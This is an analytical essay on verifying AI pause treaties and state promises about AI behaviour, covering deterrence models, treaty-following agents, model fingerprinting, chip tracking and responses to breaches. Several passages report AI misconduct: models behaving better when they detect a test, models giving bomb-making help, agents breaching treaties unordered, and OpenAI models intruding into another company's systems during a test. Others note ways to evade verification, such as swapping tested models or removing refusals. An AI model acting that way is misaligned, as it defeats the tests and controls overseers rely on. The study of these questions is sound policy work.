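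Destroying the cheater's new data centres, as Plan A allows, would punish it without requiring anyone to build a more dangerous model. The blogger Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that easy targets may tempt a rival to strike first. In a false alarm, each government might destroy the other's data centres for fear of losing its own. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because some weapons would survive a first strike. The plan's answer is that destroying a data centre in Mongolia or Canada would kill nobody, so it need not lead to war. That makes the threat easier to carry out, including by mistake.

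### Other objections and replies

The two groups disagree most about how long a pause should last. Astral Codex Ten argues that a pause meant to last many decades would collapse sooner, as arms treaties often have, and that the danger from hidden chips and more efficient methods would grow each year. Scher and colleagues reply that five years might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. They would prepare for a long halt that leaders could later shorten. Their ban on research is meant to address the problem of more efficient methods, but they concede that small teams with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

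A critic on the forum LessWrong complained that Plan A would not punish researchers for spreading new ideas, so someone might publish a method that made large data centres unnecessary. Defenders pointed out that the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and one of its authors added that banning discussion would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which is a much longer halt. The same author conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

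China might also sign and cheat. The scenario gives a secret project less than a 10 percent chance of winning and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would benefit anyway because the deal would slow America, but China would get that benefit whether or not it cheated. The value of cheating also depends on what happens if the project fails. In Gan's payoffs, a 10 percent chance of success is worth 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.22 if failure means discovery and a race, compared with 2.5 for honest cooperation. If a failed project stayed hidden while the deal continued, cheating would be worth 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.57 before subtracting the cost of the project, slightly more than honesty. Poor odds would not deter China unless inspectors were also likely to expose a failed project.

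Another reader of the blog found the idea of giving two governments a constant view of all the world's computing at least as frightening as superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their proposal but think the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence that obeyed them. They also think it unlikely that anyone will soon be able to build a superintelligence that obeys, which weakens the comparison. Their stronger argument is that some surveillance is a smaller loss than extinction, but this will persuade only people who take the risk of extinction seriously. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, dismiss that risk.

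Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They suggest building up to the treaty in stages, first with joint declarations and secure channels, then with advance notice of large training runs, and only later with limits on training. The two governments have begun to set up one such channel, for AI incidents. But Downs and colleagues' argument about easy treaties implies that even perfect compliance with those early steps would be weak evidence that either country would later stop its largest training runs.

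## Promises about how an AI system will behave, and how a rival could check them

The proposed treaties to pause frontier AI would limit chips and training operations, which inspectors can count. A state could instead keep its most capable models and promise that they will refuse certain tasks, but rivals would find that promise much harder to check.

### Respect for sovereignty as a rule for models

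Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a future in which the United States builds AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks, well before anyone else. Other governments might expect this to give it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way indefinitely through every form of power. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. But a government that feared for its survival might attack first even if its fear was mistaken, so the United States would gain by convincing rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them.

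Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their models should behave. Developers already train their models to follow such documents, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The United States has promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China, so the rule would extend existing commitments to software. In a modest version, the US government could still remove the rule, but doing so would take some effort and cause some embarrassment. In an ambitious version, every American AI system would always refuse to help destroy another state, so the government could not use AI for that purpose.

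The promise would bind only the United States, and Patell and Guest leave a multi-country version to future research. The promise would not restrict the core American programme, since the country would give up only one use of its models and could develop them as before.

Even so, the government might resist, because the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for insisting on two limits and would now have to use models that refuse some of its orders. It might accept the government's own rule more readily than a supplier's, but its commanders would still depend on software to distinguish permitted operations from forbidden ones.

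### Why a bare promise would not reassure

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game in which a rival decides whether to attack before the United States gains its advantage. An aggressive American government would gain *V* by using the advantage and lose *m* by breaking its promise, so the promise restrains it only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 10 and *m* is 3, it still gains 7 by breaking the promise.

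A government's promise about how its AI system will behave reveals little about the government's intentions, because one that meant to break the promise would make it too. The same is true of an AI company's offer to pause if its rivals do. Spending money to prove good intentions does not help either, because an aggressive government would also spend it, having even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it has its advantage.

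Powerful AI would also tend to raise *V* and lower *m*. A country that dominated all others would have little reason to fear their disapproval, and a financial penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a much richer country. A new president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise.

But the rival does not need to be certain. If it counts a war as a loss of 4 and the end of its sovereignty as a loss of 10, it does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of losing its sovereignty below 40 percent. A promise that lowered its estimate from 50 to 30 percent would prevent the attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weak measures, such as the rule for models and a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. They warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons could also backfire by making such weapons seem close.

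### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, Institute for Law and AI, 2025) proposes that two or more states agree on a treaty and that each deploy only AI agents that follow that state's instructions unless doing so would breach the treaty. The duties could be the same for every state or differ between them.

Before accepting a goal or taking an action, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the likelihood was higher than the treaty allowed. For example, an officer might tell an agent to map a foreign dam's control network when a treaty bans attacks on power grids. Mapping is not an attack, but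 it could be preparation for one, so the agent's answer would depend on how much legal risk the two governments had agreed to accept.

Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law. A human official ordered to break a treaty may refuse, tell a journalist or fear prosecution, but an AI henchman may do none of these. It might even break the treaty without an order if it judged that its government would benefit. Other states could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and might assume that it had. A government that meant to keep a treaty would therefore need a way to bind its agents to it.

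It is uncertain whether AI agents can interpret treaties well enough. AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior scores, but the judges found their substantive analysis weak. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, language models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but used a different method to reach their answers. Maas and Olasunkanmi considered the agents of 2025 too unreliable for direct use.

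### What a missile inspector can measure

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by using a detector to measure neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Any trained expert could repeat such a measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI that would detect harmful behaviour before it happens.

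A rival would have to establish four things before relying on a promise about AI, and each is easier to establish for a missile.

| What the rival must establish | For a banned missile | For a promised behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule says | A named type or a range in kilometres | A text that somebody has to interpret |
| That the system obeys it | Measurement of the missile | Tests on a sample of situations |
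| That the tested system is the one in use | The missile stays the same between visits | The owner can change the software in minutes |
| That no other exists | A search for large objects and factories | A search for a file and the chips to run it |

### Reading the rule and testing the model

Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have published the rules for their models, so a rival can at least read them. But the rules for a military version may differ, as Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon did, and a company or government can rewrite its own rules. A treaty is more stable because neither side can amend it alone.

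Governments can agree on a text and still disagree about what it requires. If American models had to respect China's sovereignty, Beijing could argue that the models must refuse to help defend Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. Washington would reject that reading, and the two governments would disagree about how the models should behave. Each country's agents might also interpret the text in their own government's favour, since current training methods tend to make models agree with their users. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the governments could test each other's agents until both governments accept the answers, whether or not the agents reason as a human lawyer would.

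Tests of this kind are widely available in 2026, but they cover only some of the situations a model might face. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a breach, we can be 95 percent confident that its breach rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An army that sent it 200,000 similar requests a year could still see up to about 200 breaches. Even that estimate holds only if the tests resemble the army's real requests, which a rival is unlikely to know, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. The owner could also rephrase a refused request until the model complied. Patell and Guest call reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem.

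### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each gave the other very little access beyond what a paying software developer has. The testers used the public interface to models already on sale, though both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests.

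Anthropic examined four OpenAI models, looking for behaviour such as flattery, help with crime and attempts to avoid being replaced. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying because, when their instructions encouraged it, they gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs or bombs or planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

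OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more false statements.

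The companies had formally equal access to each other's models, but in practice it was not quite equal. OpenAI could read the reasoning Claude wrote before answering, and quoted it at length in its report. Anthropic had to leave out any test that depended on a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its own testing software did not work with the interface the model required. Both companies warned against exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models better.

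The exercise showed that competitors can find and publish faults in each other's products without a treaty or an inspector. Neither company revealed an unreleased model or its weights, so each gave away little. A network of government AI safety institutes used Meta's Llama 3.1 for its first joint test, according to NIST, the US standards agency. That model is openly available, so access was not an issue. Neither example shows that a government would let a rival test the models its armed forces rely on.

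### Matching the tested model to the one in use

The two companies relaxed their filters for the tests, so the systems they tested differed from the ones their customers used. Under a treaty, an owner could exploit such a difference by submitting a well-behaved model for testing and deploying a different one.

Engineers can compare two copies of a model by computing a short digital fingerprint from each. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. A rival could record the fingerprint during the tests and ask for it again later, but it would need to know that the second fingerprint came from the model actually in use. To confirm this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's secrets from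 the other. Nvidia already sells AI chips with a version of this feature. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, such as the one that would own the chips.

The fingerprint would also have to cover more than the weights, because the same weights can behave well in one setting and badly in another. GPT-4.1 gave much of its harmful advice after testers had added instructions that encouraged it. The rival would have to repeat the check, since anyone who holds the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. A rival could check a model in a data centre every hour, but not one on a submarine or drone that is out of radio contact.

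### Ruling out an unrestricted copy

A government could pass every test and still keep a second model without the restriction. To rule this out, its rival would have to know about every place where such a model could run.

The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the AI chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart wrote that this could begin immediately. Chips could also reveal their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres from the server. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

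A more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could check what the chip was doing or control which other chips it communicated with, and its casing could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In February 2026 Patell and Guest thought the technology might still need several years.

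These tools are better for checking a limit on training than a promise about behaviour. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, while running a finished one takes far fewer, so a hidden copy could run at a much smaller site. Scher and Thiergart propose trying to keep the weights inside a few closely watched data centres. That guards against theft, but the owner might have made a spare copy before the inspectors arrived.

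Interviews and whistleblower rewards need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. They could become less effective if AI agents took over the work of the officials who might have talked.

A restricted model could also help build an unrestricted successor, or discover a material that engineers later use in a weapon. A rule broad enough to prevent this would block much ordinary science. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the same dilemma in arms control generally, where governments want to limit military competition without losing valuable civilian uses.

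The promise fails if any of the four findings is wrong. A rival that was 90 percent sure of each of the first three, but only 50 percent sure that no hidden copy existed, would have 36 percent confidence in the promise (0.9³ × 0.5). That might still be enough to prevent a war. If the rival also thought there was a 50 percent chance that an unrestricted United States would use its advantage, it would put the danger at 32 percent (0.64 × 0.5), below the 40 percent at which it would attack in the earlier example.

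### Inspections that reveal too much

More inspection could raise that confidence, but it could also help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In their view, a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere, but states refuse because the inspectors would also see their weaknesses. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare.

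An agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe, no agreement is possible.

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's formula shows how the first requirement works. Let λ be the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, *G* the gain from success, *k* the cost of trying and *S* what a cheater loses if the agreement ends. Inspectors catch an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Cheating does not pay when

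[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

If λ is 0.1, *G* is 12, *k* is 0.1 and *S* is 2, inspectors must catch at least half of the unsuccessful attempts. If λ rises to 0.15 and the other numbers stay the same, they must catch at least 82 percent. If any access good enough to catch more than 60 percent would expose the state to attack, an agreement can work when λ is 0.1 but not when it is 0.15. Software is likely to resemble the second case, because an owner can change it quickly and hide the change among ordinary updates. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels.

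They support the argument with cases that include Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but the office that had concealed them also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who questioned its staff or searched his palaces could have learned how to kill him, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and Washington took this as evidence that he still had banned weapons.

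In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Model weights make the conflict between verification and secrecy worse, because an inspector who copied them would have the model itself, whereas an inspector who examines a missile does not acquire it. The inspector's government could run the model, remove its refusals and study its mistakes. If the inspected country was ahead, it would also lose much of its lead. Commercial and military versions may share the same weights, so even inspecting a civilian company could expose the model its country's armed forces use.

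Letting a rival test military software can be dangerous even if the rival never copies it. A rival allowed to show a targeting system thousands of pictures of ships would learn whether the system spares hospital ships, as the rule might require, but also which paint or decoys make it mistake a destroyer for a hospital ship.

Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents would ease this conflict, since a state whose agents refuse to cheat would need less monitoring. But the rival would still have to inspect the agents' software, which may be more secret than the conduct it controls. The proposal helps only if that inspection reveals less than constant monitoring of everything the agents do.

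A trusted execution environment could serve the same purpose as the INF sensor by reporting only whether a model passed the agreed tests. But both sides would have to trust the chip it runs on, and Chinese officials already suspected that American chips contained backdoors. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether each side has complied, but each government would have to believe that the inspector was competent, impartial and safe from the other's spies.

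### Answering a breach that nobody ordered

An AI system may break a rule that its owner meant to keep, as OpenAI's models did in 2026 when they broke into another company's systems during a test. A government that discovers such a breach therefore can't assume that somebody ordered it, as it could if it found a banned missile. Under the international law of state responsibility, a government answers for its officials even when they exceed their instructions. Maas and Olasunkanmi would treat AI agents the same way, so that a state could not escape responsibility by blaming its software. That would still leave open how the other side should respond to a breach.

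Suppose the United States and China agree to keep their AI agents out of each other's power grids. Then a Chinese agent looking for market data enters an American utility's network without orders from Beijing. If any breach ended the agreement, and each country had a 10 percent chance of such an accident every year, the agreement would have a 12 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.81¹⁰).

The United States could copy China's misconduct by ending its own restraint and letting its agents enter Chinese networks. This would threaten China, but it would also expose the United States to its own agents' mistakes. An agent that accidentally caused a blackout in a Chinese city might start a much larger conflict. Copying the misconduct makes most sense when the rule served only to reassure the rival, because dropping a rule that also protected the country keeping it would hurt both sides.

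Suspending China's access to American data centres would be safer and easier to reverse. But China would probably suspend American access in return, and both states would lose their inspectors just when they needed to know whether the breach was deliberate. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that plans to openly break an agreement first shuts the inspectors out, so China might also take the suspension as preparation for an American breach.

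Penalties in another field, such as trade or access to chips, can match the seriousness of a breach without repeating the harm. They work best if the violator knows how to get them lifted, which was not true of the tariffs that followed Chinese hacking. They also require proof of who was responsible, and an intrusion by an AI agent may be as hard to trace as any other intrusion.

China could instead report the intrusion, hand over the agent's records, correct the fault and let American experts test the repair. It could send the first message through the planned US-China incident channel. A government will report its own accidents only if it expects a smaller penalty for reporting them than for concealing them. If a concealed breach has a 30 percent chance of discovery and discovery would bring a penalty of 10 units, the expected penalty for concealment is 3, so the penalty after a prompt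 report must be below 3.

A government could call a deliberate attack an accident. One incident may not settle whether it is lying, but several can. Suppose the United States starts out thinking China is ten times as likely to be honest as to be cheating, and that an honest country has an incident in 10 percent of years and a cheating one in 50 percent. After one year with an incident, honesty is still twice as likely as cheating. After three such years in a row, cheating is more than twelve times as likely as honesty. The United States could therefore accept a report and a repair the first time, and impose penalties if the breaches continued or China hid one.

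Patell and Guest consider penalties that would need no decision. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them if the United States broke its promise. More drastically, a switch might cut power to US military data centres once sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a milder version, in which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

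Automatic penalties are more credible because no leader can decide to waive them, but they can be triggered by false alarms. A detector with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day would have about a 31 percent chance of producing at least one over ten years. An enemy would also have a strong motive to forge the evidence that triggers a penalty. For breaches that may be accidental, a short delay in which people can examine the evidence seems worth making the penalty less certain.

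A delay would be much more dangerous if the breach were a hidden, unrestricted model already designing weapons. Repairing the model would not erase the designs, and its owner might gain a decisive lead before any trade penalty took effect. A rival that found such a model would have good reason to end its own restraint at once.
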